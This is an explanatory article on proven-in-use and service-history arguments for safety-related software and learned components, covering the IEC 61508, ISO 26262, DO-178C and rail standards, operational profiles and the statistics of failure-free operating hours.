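# Operating history as evidence of reliability: proven-in-use arguments for software and machine-learning components

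## What does it mean to say software is proven in use?

A proven-in-use argument is a claim that a component is fit for a safety-related job because of its record in earlier use. Engineers make such arguments for pressure transmitters, operating systems and flight software; in aviation, they call the record "service history". In a typical case, a supplier sells industrial temperature sensors, each containing a small computer whose program was not developed to a safety standard. The sensors have run in customers' plants for years, and no customer has reported a failure. A new customer wants one for a system that shuts a process down when it overheats, where a wrong reading could kill someone. The supplier would like to offer the sensors' record in place of the development evidence it doesn't have.

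*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) gives figures for a similar fictional case. A supplier has 100 sensors in the field running version 1.4 of the software, with about a year of data on each. That amounts to a little over half a million operating hours, without one failure of the kind that would be dangerous in the new system. The new customer's conditions lie within the sensor's specification. The only difference is that new sensors carry the successor to a minor chip that its maker has discontinued, and the maker has extensive tests to show that the successor behaves exactly like the old chip.

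A proven-in-use argument has three parts. The first is an operating record, which logs the component's exposure (in hours, miles or demands) and its failures. The second is a claim that the component has not changed, so that the exact build on offer is the one that produced the record. The third is a claim that the new use resembles the old one. All three have to hold. Half a million hours on version 1.3 are not evidence for version 1.4 until somebody shows that the difference between them is harmless, and a spotless record from a cool, dry warehouse is poor evidence that the component will be reliable in a furnace. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a short guide from an industry body, includes the same parts in its minimum evidence: recorded hours in use, a formal system for collecting failure data, firmware revision records, and evidence that the application is "clearly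 comparable".

### Who wants the argument, and why

The term "proven in use" comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard requires developers to follow prescribed methods from specification through testing and to keep records showing that they did. Much useful software has no such records. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) mentions process-control software that is widely used across Europe but whose makers never followed the standard. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) lists the usual candidates for such an argument: off-the-shelf products, products certified under another standard, and products certified for a lower level of safety than the new job needs.

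Cost is another reason to argue that software is proven in use. Ricque (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, described a plant technician who has just had a few days' training on the standard. The technician's boss won't buy certified equipment because each new type of device makes the spare-parts store more expensive, so the boss asks the technician to show that the existing equipment is good enough. Some plant owners also believe, and Ricque agrees, that certified products perform worse than the equipment they already have. Manufacturers hope for a cheaper certificate when a new product contains old software. Aviation has seen the same pressure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report and oppose strong lobbying to allow software that was not developed to any standard into safety-critical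 use on the basis of its service history.

### Random and systematic failure

Part of that opposition rests on a distinction that all the standards make. A random failure is a hardware failure from wear or physical chance, as when a relay contact corrodes or a capacitor dries out. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Software doesn't wear out, and all its failures are systematic.

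Systematic faults are common. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so in nearly two thirds of the incidents it was present before the system entered service. Later changes caused another 20%, which is a reason to take the "unchanged" part of a proven-in-use argument seriously.

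Engineers can estimate the rate of random failures from large numbers of similar parts. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2011), SIST's Slovenian edition of IEC 61508, states in its introduction that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It then allows a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the numerical target as achieved, so good process substitutes for a measured result. A proven-in-use argument relies instead on how the component has behaved in operation, because its development process is unknown or inadequate.

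### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

Software can have a probability of failure even though its failures are deterministic. Many engineers object that a given program with a given input either always works or always fails, so a "probability of failure" seems like a category mistake. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepted that software is deterministic but rejected that conclusion. A fault causes the same failure whenever the exact circumstances repeat, but nobody knows in advance when users will next encounter them.

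Suppose a deterministic program accepts 1,000,000 possible inputs and gives a wrong answer on exactly 2 of them. Suppose also that in its present job every input is equally likely and independent of the others. The chance that the next input causes a failure is then 2 in 1,000,000, and the first failure takes 500,000 inputs on average.

Suppose the same program runs at a second site where those 2 inputs are each a hundred times more likely. Each now arrives with probability 1 in 10,000, so the chance of failure rises to 2 in 10,000 per input and the average wait for a failure falls to 5,000 inputs. The probability of processing 10,000 inputs without a failure drops from about 98% at the first site to about 14% at the second. An assessor who saw the first site's clean record but never asked about the inputs would not know this.

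The probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a component meets in use is its operational profile. Each occasion on which the component has to act is a demand. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn from its operational profile. For a deterministic program that keeps no memory between demands, it is a plain sum:

pfd = Σ Q(d) × w(d)

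Here d runs over all possible inputs, Q(d) is the probability that the profile assigns to input d, and w(d) is 1 if the program gets d wrong and 0 if it gets d right. Because w depends on the program and Q depends on where and how it is used, a pfd can only be quoted for a program in a particular use.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband recount that one of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. The fault had been in the software from the beginning, but the operational profile changed as operators learned to type fast enough to trigger it.

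Ladkin's sensor fails in a similar way. Its old plants ran at around 100°C, with rare spikes to 500°C and caustic fumes, and operators shut down and restarted the plant after each spike. The new system reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. The successor chip is also more sensitive to these conditions than the old one and raises more error signals, sometimes four at once. Version 1.4 can log two such bursts, but on the third its memory buffer overflows and the software stops. In the old plants, the restart had always reset the software before this happened. In the new system, the sensor fails about once a fortnight. The software is the same version that ran for half a million hours without failure, but the chip's error signals are also inputs, and their distribution has changed.

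Matthew Squair, in the exchange with Ricque, drew a more radical lesson from this story. He argued that if the environment never triggers a fatal fault, the software could run for a thousand years without failing, so hours are the wrong measure for systematic faults and one hour is as informative as a thousand. He is right that the hours prove nothing about a different environment, but their number still matters within the same environment, because hours stand in for draws from the operational profile. A program with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 will very likely survive ten demands and very likely fail within ten thousand, so the longer failure-free record largely rules out a probability that high in that environment.

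Other critics accept that inputs are uncertain but doubt that the probability of failure stays constant. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have collected 35,040 failure-free hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Jensen (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argued from experience with military systems that failures in combat are too irregular and interdependent for classical probability to describe. These are serious objections to particular calculations, but they don't support the idea that determinism makes probability meaningless. Littlewood, in the message Jensen was answering, did not claim that the simple models fit every system.

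### Failure rates and assurance levels

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) suits components that act only when needed, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the requirement was a pfd of 1 in 1,000, according to Littlewood. Components that work continuously need a failure rate instead, meaning the expected number of failures per hour or per mile of operation. Littlewood's example is aircraft flight control, where the requirement might be one failure in a billion flight hours. Like a pfd, a failure rate holds only for a given operational profile.

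Standards group such targets into assurance levels, which demand more rigour as the harm a failure could do increases. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) for cars, and aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs). A SIL applies to a safety function, such as "open the relief valve when the pressure passes a set limit", and the parts that carry out the function inherit it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the numerical bands. The middle column applies to functions that are needed less than once a year on average, and the right-hand column applies to those that are needed more often or run all the time.

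| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Only dangerous failures count here, such as a sensor stuck at a low reading. A sensor that triggers a needless shutdown is usually just expensive. Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. It fails at most once in 200 demands, so if the plant needs it once a year, it fails to act about once in 200 years.

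On these scales, the toy program's initial failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is better than the SIL 4 band. The change of site alone raises it to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band. Ladkin's sensor had a SIL 1 target of at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. One every two weeks is roughly 300 times that rate.

Lundteigen points out that a SIL also sets how much effort goes into hardware architecture, software methods and tools, and that the calculated failure rates leave out some kinds of failure. In aviation, the link between level and failure rate is weaker still. Daniels and Tudor quote a warning in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, that development to a given level does not imply a failure rate. A supplier who shows that a component's failure rate falls in the SIL 2 band has answered only part of what an assessor will ask.

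### Testing, and curves that extrapolate

Two other kinds of evidence resemble an operating record but support different claims. Pre-release testing usually looks for faults, so testers pick inputs where bugs are common, such as values at the edge of the permitted range. These inputs don't follow the operational profile, so a clean result doesn't give a pfd. Statistical testing does draw its inputs from a simulated profile, and the mathematics is the same as for an operating record, but somebody has to guess the profile. Real use supplies the actual profile, at least for the old job, but nobody is checking every output.

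Reliability-growth models use failure data from a program that is still changing. After each failure, the developers fix the fault and run the program again, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood describes, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. The running time had grown nearly twelvefold but the estimate less than fourfold, because developers find and fix the frequent faults early, while the rare ones remain. Littlewood also cites a set of IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of running.

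For safety work, Littlewood worries more that the latest fix may have introduced a fault whose severity can't be judged from the earlier trend. His conservative approach is to treat the program after a fix as a new program and count only the failure-free running since then. A strict proven-in-use argument does the same, since it relies on the record of a single version, not a trend across versions.

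### Components that learn

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network. A conventional program may contain a line that opens a valve above 200°C, and a reviewer can check that line against the specification. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images consists of millions of parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. No line in it describes a pedestrian, and developers use training because nobody could write that description in full. Lundteigen writes that the specification is only implicit in the training data, that reviewers can't check the code as they would for a conventional system, and that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions.

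The definitions above still apply to a trained network with fixed parameters, because it turns inputs into outputs and gets some of them wrong, so it has a pfd relative to a profile. Some models, including most chatbots, also pick their outputs partly at random. Schäbe and Braband's model covers this by treating chance inside the software the same way as chance in the environment.

An operating record is more tempting as evidence for a learned component than for the sensor, because there is no full specification to check the component against and little to gain from reading its code. But a version of a learned component is one exact set of trained parameters with its surrounding code, so any retraining produces a new version, including fine-tuning, which is a further round of training on a smaller set of data. Retraining can change every parameter in the network at once, so a reviewer can't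 check the change line by line as they could a patch to the sensor's software.

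## What do certification standards demand of an operating record?

Standards committees wrote their rules on operating history for components like the temperature sensor, which stay the same until somebody decides to change them. A standard lists what a developer must do and document, and an applicant gets credit when an assessor accepts the operating record in place of some of the required evidence. Industries differ a good deal in how much of this evidence a record can replace, but none lets it replace everything.

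### IEC 61508: route 2S

IEC 61508 gives a developer three ways to show that a component is sufficiently free of design faults. Route 1S is to develop it by the standard's methods. Route 2S is to show that it is proven in use. Route 3S, for existing software only, is to assess the software's earlier development, which did not follow the standard.

The requirements for route 2S are in clause 7.4.10 of part 2. The component must have a clearly restricted and specified function, so a pressure transmitter is a better candidate than a general-purpose operating system. The applicant documents the history of one specific configuration and shows that its dangerous failure rate stayed within the target. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. "Conditions of use" covers anything that might trigger a design fault, including the physical environment, operating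 modes, interfaces to other systems and the way people handle the equipment.

If the new use differs in any way from the recorded one, the applicant must do an impact analysis, combining analysis and testing to show that dangerous design faults remain unlikely enough for the new use. If the component has functions that the record doesn't cover, the applicant must also show that those functions can't interfere with the safety functions. An assessor should expect more evidence when the component is more complex or novel, and when the SIL is higher.

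An applicant who succeeds may use the component in safety functions up to a given SIL, but only with respect to design faults. For software, part 3 also requires a safety manual that describes the component precisely enough for somebody to assess it. The applicant must still calculate the rate of random hardware failures and meet the requirements for hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of hardware faults a subsystem can suffer and still do its job. Two sensors, either of which can shut the plant down, have a fault tolerance of one. If the new function requires a fault tolerance of one, a single sensor is not enough, however long it has run without failing.

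### ISO 26262: the candidate

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Part 8 has a clause on the "proven in use argument", with separate requirements for the credit claimed, the minimum information about the component, its modifications and its field data. The standard calls the component a "candidate", meaning an item or element whose definition and conditions of use are identical, or very nearly identical, to those of one already on the road.

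Suppose a carmaker wants to reuse a brake-light controller from one model in the next. It must identify the exact controller and the safety requirements that applied in the old model. It must also analyse every change since the observation period began, including new calibration data, a different production process or a hotter mounting position. It then searches the field data for "observable incidents", which are failures that were reported to the manufacturer, that the controller caused and that could have violated a safety goal. The carmaker therefore needs a working system for monitoring cars in the field, and more service time for a higher ASIL. It gets credit only for the safety activities that the argument covers.

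Part 8 treats software tools, such as compilers, separately. "Increased confidence from use" is one of the kinds of evidence it provides for there.

### Aviation: DO-178C and its relatives

Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of today's DO-178C, set 66 objectives for level A. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes service history as one of a few "alternative methods" an applicant can use to meet some of those objectives without the usual evidence. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reports that the committee that revised the standard kept this method, expanded the guidance and added the length of the history to the criteria.

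There are now seven criteria:

- control over the software's configuration
- effectiveness of problem reporting
- stability and maturity of the software
- relevance of the earlier environment
- length of the history
- error rates actually observed
- impact of modifications

The FAA-sponsored study *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) details what an applicant must show to use service history as evidence. The applicant must count exposure in a unit that suits the software and show that the count is accurate and complete. Pothon gives the example of landing-gear software, which needs a count of demands because it runs only occasionally. The applicant must also identify every change made during the period and determine whether it makes the earlier history irrelevant. They must then show by analysis that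 earlier users exercised the functions the new aircraft needs, in all operating modes. Code that was inactive during the service history must stay inactive in the new aircraft, because the history contains no experience of running it.

An in-service problem adds to the error rate, and if it reveals a design or coding error, the applicant also has to ask which step in the development process let it through. An isolated lapse need not invalidate the service history, but a systemic weakness may, because it suggests that the software still contains other faults of the same kind.

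DO-178C sets no minimum number of hours. An applicant needs more history if the software level is higher, the new operating environment differs from the old one, the history has to satisfy more objectives or there is little other evidence. The applicant writes a certification plan, agreed with the authority, that defines what counts as an error, what error rate is acceptable and which problems would invalidate the history. Ferrell and Ferrell's worksheets include a check that the applicant proposed the acceptable rate before analysing the data. This is a sensible precaution, because an applicant who has already seen the data could choose a rate that the data meet.

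Even an excellent operating record addresses only part of the standard. The 66 objectives of DO-178B fall into six areas, and Ferrell and Ferrell found that service history directly addresses only verification and configuration management, which includes problem reporting. This is still a substantial contribution, because verification accounts for about 60% of the objectives. But service history provides no direct evidence about planning, development or quality assurance. Committee members tried several times to draw up tables showing which objectives a record could replace, but the wider community never accepted them.

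DO-178B's reasoning on service history also has a gap. A service-history argument is a claim about how many errors remain in the software and how often they will cause failures, yet the standard's committee had concluded that no available method could estimate such probabilities with enough confidence. Ferrell and Ferrell write that this led to a "virtual moratorium" on software reliability as an alternative method. The committee instead let applicants argue for service history qualitatively, which is why the criteria focus on the quality of the record and give no formula for turning it into a failure rate.

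When software that already has approval is reused, a bad record can block the reuse, but the positive evidence comes from the earlier approval. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular, tells applicants to check the software's usage history for safety-related service difficulties, mandatory corrective orders and open problem reports, and to plan to resolve any related deficiencies. The original approval can carry over if the history is acceptable, the old software level is high enough and the software needs no modification. If it does need modification, the applicant performs a change impact analysis to find out what to verify again.

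DO-254 covers airborne electronic hardware, and DO-278A covers software in ground systems such as air traffic control. Mutuel and colleagues compared them with DO-178C item by item, and these are the differences that matter most to an applicant:

| | DO-178C (airborne software) | DO-254 (airborne hardware) | DO-278A (ground systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | All seven apply | One or more of four: similar usage, design evidence for the proposed configuration, treatment of design errors, actual failure rates | As DO-178C, but with the number and severity of failures in place of error rates |
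| Source of the record | Applicant agrees it with the authority | Any previous or current use, including outside aviation | Hours in service, or time under test or evaluation |
| Length | Depends on level, environment, objectives and other evidence | No explicit requirement | As DO-178C |
| Safety-related problems | Applicant confirms that all are corrected | Architecture or extra verification can compensate for an unfixed problem | A failure may invalidate all experience from before its correction |

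DO-254 requires additional evidence for levels A and B, including a demonstration that earlier use exercised the component sufficiently, even though it looks the most lenient of the standards. The European Aviation Safety Agency has also published minimum operating hours for off-the-shelf hardware.

### Rail and nuclear power

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, gives operating history a limited role. Its tables of techniques have listed "high confidence demonstrated by use" as an option when some other evidence is missing. For the higher integrity levels, the tables have called for a safety analysis and a record of even minor changes.

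European rail law has a broader version of the same idea. As Mutuel and colleagues describe it, a company can justify a change to a railway by comparison with a "reference system". That system must be proven in use with an acceptable level of safety, still be acceptable in the country concerned, and operate under similar conditions with similar interfaces. British guidance warns that service history alone is unlikely to be enough for a high-integrity system, because the required failure rates are so low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept any service history for software at the highest level of criticality.

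### The temperature sensor and the FAA's questions

Ferrell and Ferrell drew on the DO-178B criteria and practice in other industries to write 88 questions, grouped under problem reporting, operation, environment and time. They wrote the questions for aircraft equipment, but the questions also apply to Ladkin's temperature sensor, with its clean record on version 1.4 and its successor chip.

Forty-five of the questions concern problem reporting. The supplier can link its record to one software version, which is a good start. An assessor would then ask whether customers knew that the supplier was collecting problem reports, whether the sensor displays an error when something goes wrong, and whether the supplier logs repeat occurrences and faults found in its own laboratory. Ferrell and Ferrell warn that users who find a workaround may stop reporting a problem. The sensor's old users had a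 workaround without knowing it, because restarting the plant after each temperature spike also reset the software.

An assessor uses the questions on operation to compare people, procedures and operating modes. Restarting after a spike is a procedure that the new plant doesn't follow, so a careful assessor should catch the difference here. Ferrell and Ferrell's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996. It had inherited a function from Ariane 4 that kept aligning the navigation platform for 50 seconds, to suit a launch sequence no longer in use. The function had worked well on Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 didn't need it after lift-off. An error in that code shut down the backup processor and led to faulty output from the primary one, and the rocket veered off course.

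In the handbook, "environment" mainly means the computing environment: processor, memory, interfaces and error handling. One of its questions is whether the product encounters the same exceptions in both environments. For the sensor, the correct answer is no, because the successor chip raises more error signals in heat and fumes. The supplier would probably answer yes, because the chip maker's tests indicate that the two chips behave identically. To get the correct answer, the assessor would have to ask whether those tests included several hours a day at 500°C.

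Sometimes even a careful comparison might not help. Ferrell and Ferrell cite the American Patriot missile system that failed to intercept an Iraqi missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its designers had expected it to run for hours at a time against aircraft, but its users ran it for days against ballistic missiles, and its clock error grew until the system could no longer defend its target. Ferrell and Ferrell think this fault would have been harder to detect beforehand than Ariane's, because it depended on how the users had changed the whole environment.

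The questions on time deal with what to count. A long cruise adds little to the operating experience of software that runs only during landing, so total flight hours would overstate that experience. Ferrell and Ferrell also note that a supplier may have 10,000 copies in use but only 10 in conditions like the new ones. For the sensor, the relevant count is how many times a third burst of error signals occurred without a restart in between, not the half a million hours. The record contains no such event.

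The assessor wouldn't have to reject the sensor on these answers, because the handbook recommends extra verification where the history leaves a gap. Here that could be a test that sends three bursts to the sensor without restarting it, which would expose the overflow at once. The impact analysis in IEC 61508 should lead to the same test. But neither the questions nor the clause identifies the restart as the difference that matters, so somebody has to know both the plant and the software well enough to make the connection.

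### How the route fares in practice

Ferrell and Ferrell reported in 2002 that applicants made little use of service history because they struggled to show that it was relevant and sufficient. In 2016, Mutuel and colleagues at the avionics manufacturer Thales found little improvement. They turned the existing criteria into decision diagrams, and most paths through them ended with the applicant discarding the history. They thought applicants could in principle use service history for both hardware and software at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, but the industry was considering it only for level D hardware. Mutuel and colleagues had no actual software histories to analyse.

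This is the judgement of engineers at one company, not a count of applications. The diagrams are also designed so that almost any negative answer counts against the history, which makes rejection likely. Still, the FAA had commissioned the study as part of its search for alternatives to the normal process, and the researchers wanted to make the route more usable, so they had good reason to report any successful software case they knew of.

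Much of the difficulty is in collecting the data. Airlines may leave the flight hours out of an event report. A repair centre in a hurry may replace a whole set of components without finding out which one failed, then discard the parts that could have shown the cause. The airline wants its aircraft back in service and the repair centre wants to meet its deadline, so neither has much reason to collect evidence for someone else's future certification. Mutuel and colleagues recommend that manufacturers build data collection into a product from the start, for example by logging operating time and the conditions at each failure. If a supplier first considers a proven-in-use argument ten years after launch, the necessary data probably won't exist.

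Operating history might work as certification evidence only for level D software, where applicants need it least. According to Pothon, DO-178C no longer requires applicants at this level to submit low-level requirements or source code as certification evidence, partly to make off-the-shelf software easier to use. For more critical software, where the missing development evidence is a serious obstacle, the history has to meet a higher standard. An applicant can sometimes reduce the problem by limiting the harm the component can do. Ferrell and Ferrell suggest isolating it from critical functions, adding a software "wrapper" that checks its inputs, or using an independent monitor to check its behaviour. They warn that such additions can make the system more complex, and so less safe.

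Mutuel and colleagues also proposed a simpler scheme that would treat the product as a black box. It would grant credit at each level after a minimum number of flight hours, provided that the product had shown few enough faults. No certification project had used the scheme. The researchers had no statistics on design faults, so they based the minimum hours on the assumption that design faults occur as often as random hardware failures. Nothing in the study supports that assumption, and for software it could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

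### The dispute over the IEC criteria

Germany's national committee was also dissatisfied with IEC 61508's criteria, particularly for software. For existing software, the 2010 edition refers applicants to clause 7.4.10 of part 2, which covers both hardware and software components. The committee's efforts led to IEC TS 61508-3-1, a 2016 technical specification on reusing existing software in safety functions. IEC publishes technical specifications when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full standard, so the document did not settle the matter.

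One practical argument for committees to keep the proven-in-use route, despite its many difficulties, concerns software already in use. The makers of the process-control software that Ladkin and Littlewood describe can't go back and develop it by the prescribed methods. If plant owners had to replace it, they would lose programs whose common faults users have already found and get new ones with unknown faults.

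Operation can also reveal faults that a well-documented development process misses. Mutuel and colleagues note that software can comply fully with DO-178C and still behave wrongly because the system specification was wrong. In the British study of control-system incidents, specification was the most common category of primary cause. Years of use in the same job may expose such mistakes. This is a good reason to accept operating history alongside development evidence, but a weaker reason to accept it as a replacement, because a new job brings a new specification, which may contain mistakes that use in the old job never exposed.

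Committees have begun work on third editions of both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, so the clauses on proven-in-use arguments may change.

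## How many hours without failure does a claim need?

DO-178C gives applicants seven criteria for a service history but no formula. A few lines of algebra give a formula for a record without failures.

Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. The probability that it gets through n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 demands, so 100 demands without a failure is weak evidence that p is below 0.01. For 299 demands it is less than 5%, so 299 demands without a failure is much better evidence.

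An assessor who wants confidence level C picks the n at which a component exactly at the limit would pass with probability 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

To claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no more than p, an assessor needs about 3/p demands without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. The figure is 4.6/p at 99% confidence and 1.2/p at 70%. To claim that a shutdown system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, a supplier therefore needs about 3,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, 4,600 at 99% or 1,200 at 70%.

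Strictly, 95% confidence means that an assessor who always applies the 95% rule will let through at most 1 in 20 of the components that are worse than the limit. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, and most engineers read it that way. But the chance that a particular component is good also depends on how many bad ones suppliers bring to the assessor, which the formula does not include.

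For a component that runs continuously, hours replace demands. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving T hours is e^(−λT), and the same steps give

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The number of failure-free hours needed to support a claimed failure rate is 3.0 divided by that rate at 95% confidence, 4.6 divided by it at 99%, and 1.2 divided by it at 70%. Ladkin's temperature sensor needed a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which requires 300,000 hours without failure at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%. The sensor had run for just over half a million hours, which was enough for both. But the formula is valid only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and the inputs in the new plant did not.

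### When the record contains failures

With some failures in the record, the assessor asks how likely a component at the limit would have been to fail that few times or fewer. For one failure, the probability of at most one in T hours is e^(−λT) × (1 + λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives λT = 4.74, so a single failure raises the 95% requirement from 3.0/λ to about 4.7/λ. The general solution uses the chi-squared distribution, which statisticians have long since tabulated:

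T = χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2λ

Here f is the number of failures, and χ²(C; 2f + 2) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's guide for engineers, traces the formula to ISO 26262 and shows that it also reproduces the figures in IEC 61508. Dividing these multipliers by the target rate gives the hours needed:

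| Failures in the record | 70% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.62 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 10 | 12.47 | 16.96 | 20.14 |

When there are ten or more failures, Analog Devices suggests estimating the failure rate by dividing failures by hours. Ten failures in 100 million hours give an estimate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, with a 95% upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. With no failures, the same division gives zero, which is not a credible estimate, so the bound matters most for records without failures.

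Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 radiotherapy machines had run for about 50,000 hours without failure by the day before the first known overdose, counting each treatment as an hour. That supports a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95% confidence, which is too high even for SIL 1. By January 1987 the exposure had doubled, but there had been six failures, so the formula with f = 6 gives a bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, twice the earlier one. Even this bound is generous, because the manufacturer had probably changed the software in between.

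Some assessors won't count failures this way. They regard any systematic failure as unacceptable, so the supplier must fix the fault and start again from zero. Analog Devices has doubts about this, partly because it is hard to tell whether a failure in the field was systematic. But a good argument for the stricter rule is that counting failures can reward a supplier for leaving a known fault in the product, which no assessor should do. A supplier who fixes the fault needs 3.0/λ new hours on the fixed version, while one who leaves it in place needs 4.74/λ hours in total. If the failure happens after more than about 1.75/λ hours, leaving the fault in place is the quicker way to meet the target.

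### What the standards ask for

Under Annex D of IEC 61508-7, a continuously running function at SIL 2 needs 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence or 46 million at 99%. ISO 26262 uses 70% confidence, so a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour needs 12 million hours.

EN 50129 recommends one million hours for SIL 3 and SIL 4, with at least two years' experience on different equipment. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard doesn't explain the figure. ED-153, European guidance on software for air navigation services, sets software assurance levels from 1 (the strictest) to 4. Mutuel and colleagues report that it calls for a year of failure-free service (8,760 hours) at level 2 and six months (4,380 hours) at level 3. It doesn't allow an argument from operating history at level 1, and level 4 software rarely needs one. These periods come from engineering judgement and operating experience, and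 ED-153 rules out using reliability models to justify the length of a record.

The black-box scheme that Mutuel and colleagues proposed in 2016 would require more than 10⁶ flight hours for level A, 10⁴ for level B and 10² for level C. Level D would require one flight hour.

The third column of this table gives the failure rate that each record would support at 95% confidence if it contained no failures. The fourth gives the rate that the function or aircraft is supposed to achieve. For EN 50129, the fourth column uses the IEC 61508 bands for continuous operation.

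| Rule | Hours required | Rate supported at 95% | Rate sought, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-7, SIL 2, 95% | 30 million | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508-7, SIL 2, 99% | 46 million | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| ISO 26262-8, 70% | 12 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| EN 50129, SIL 3 and 4 | 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
| ED-153, level 2 | 8,760 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | set by judgement |
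| ED-153, level 3 | 4,380 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | set by judgement |
| 2016 proposal, level A | 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2016 proposal, level B | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2016 proposal, level C | 100 | 3 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

A year without failure, which ED-153 requires at level 2, shows with 95% confidence only that a program fails no more than about once every four months on average. One million hours without failure supports a claim of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour at the same confidence. That rate is in the SIL 1 band and is 3,000 times the 10⁻⁹ that level A implies.

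### Why the figures disagree

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 use the same formula, and the gap between them comes from their choice of confidence level. At 70% confidence, a component whose failure rate is at the limit has a 30% chance of passing, and one with twice that rate has a 9% chance. At 95% confidence, those chances fall to 5% and 0.25%. The standards also differ in what they use the result to show. According to Analog Devices, IEC 61508 uses it to show that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults, while ISO 26262 uses it to show a low enough rate of both systematic and random failures.

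Sources also disagree, less obviously, about which end of a SIL band to use. For SIL 2, Annex D uses the lower end, 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives 30 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood use the upper end in their tables and get 3 million. Schäbe and Braband, citing IEC 61508, give a minimum of 300,000 hours for SIL 1, which is also an upper-end figure, since the lower end would require 3 million.

This factor of ten can decide a case. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use a real-time operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. On their figures the client needs 30 million hours at 95% confidence and has far more than enough. By Annex D's method the client needs 300 million and has a third of that. (Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument anyway, because nobody could show that the system's future inputs will be distributed like its past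 ones.)

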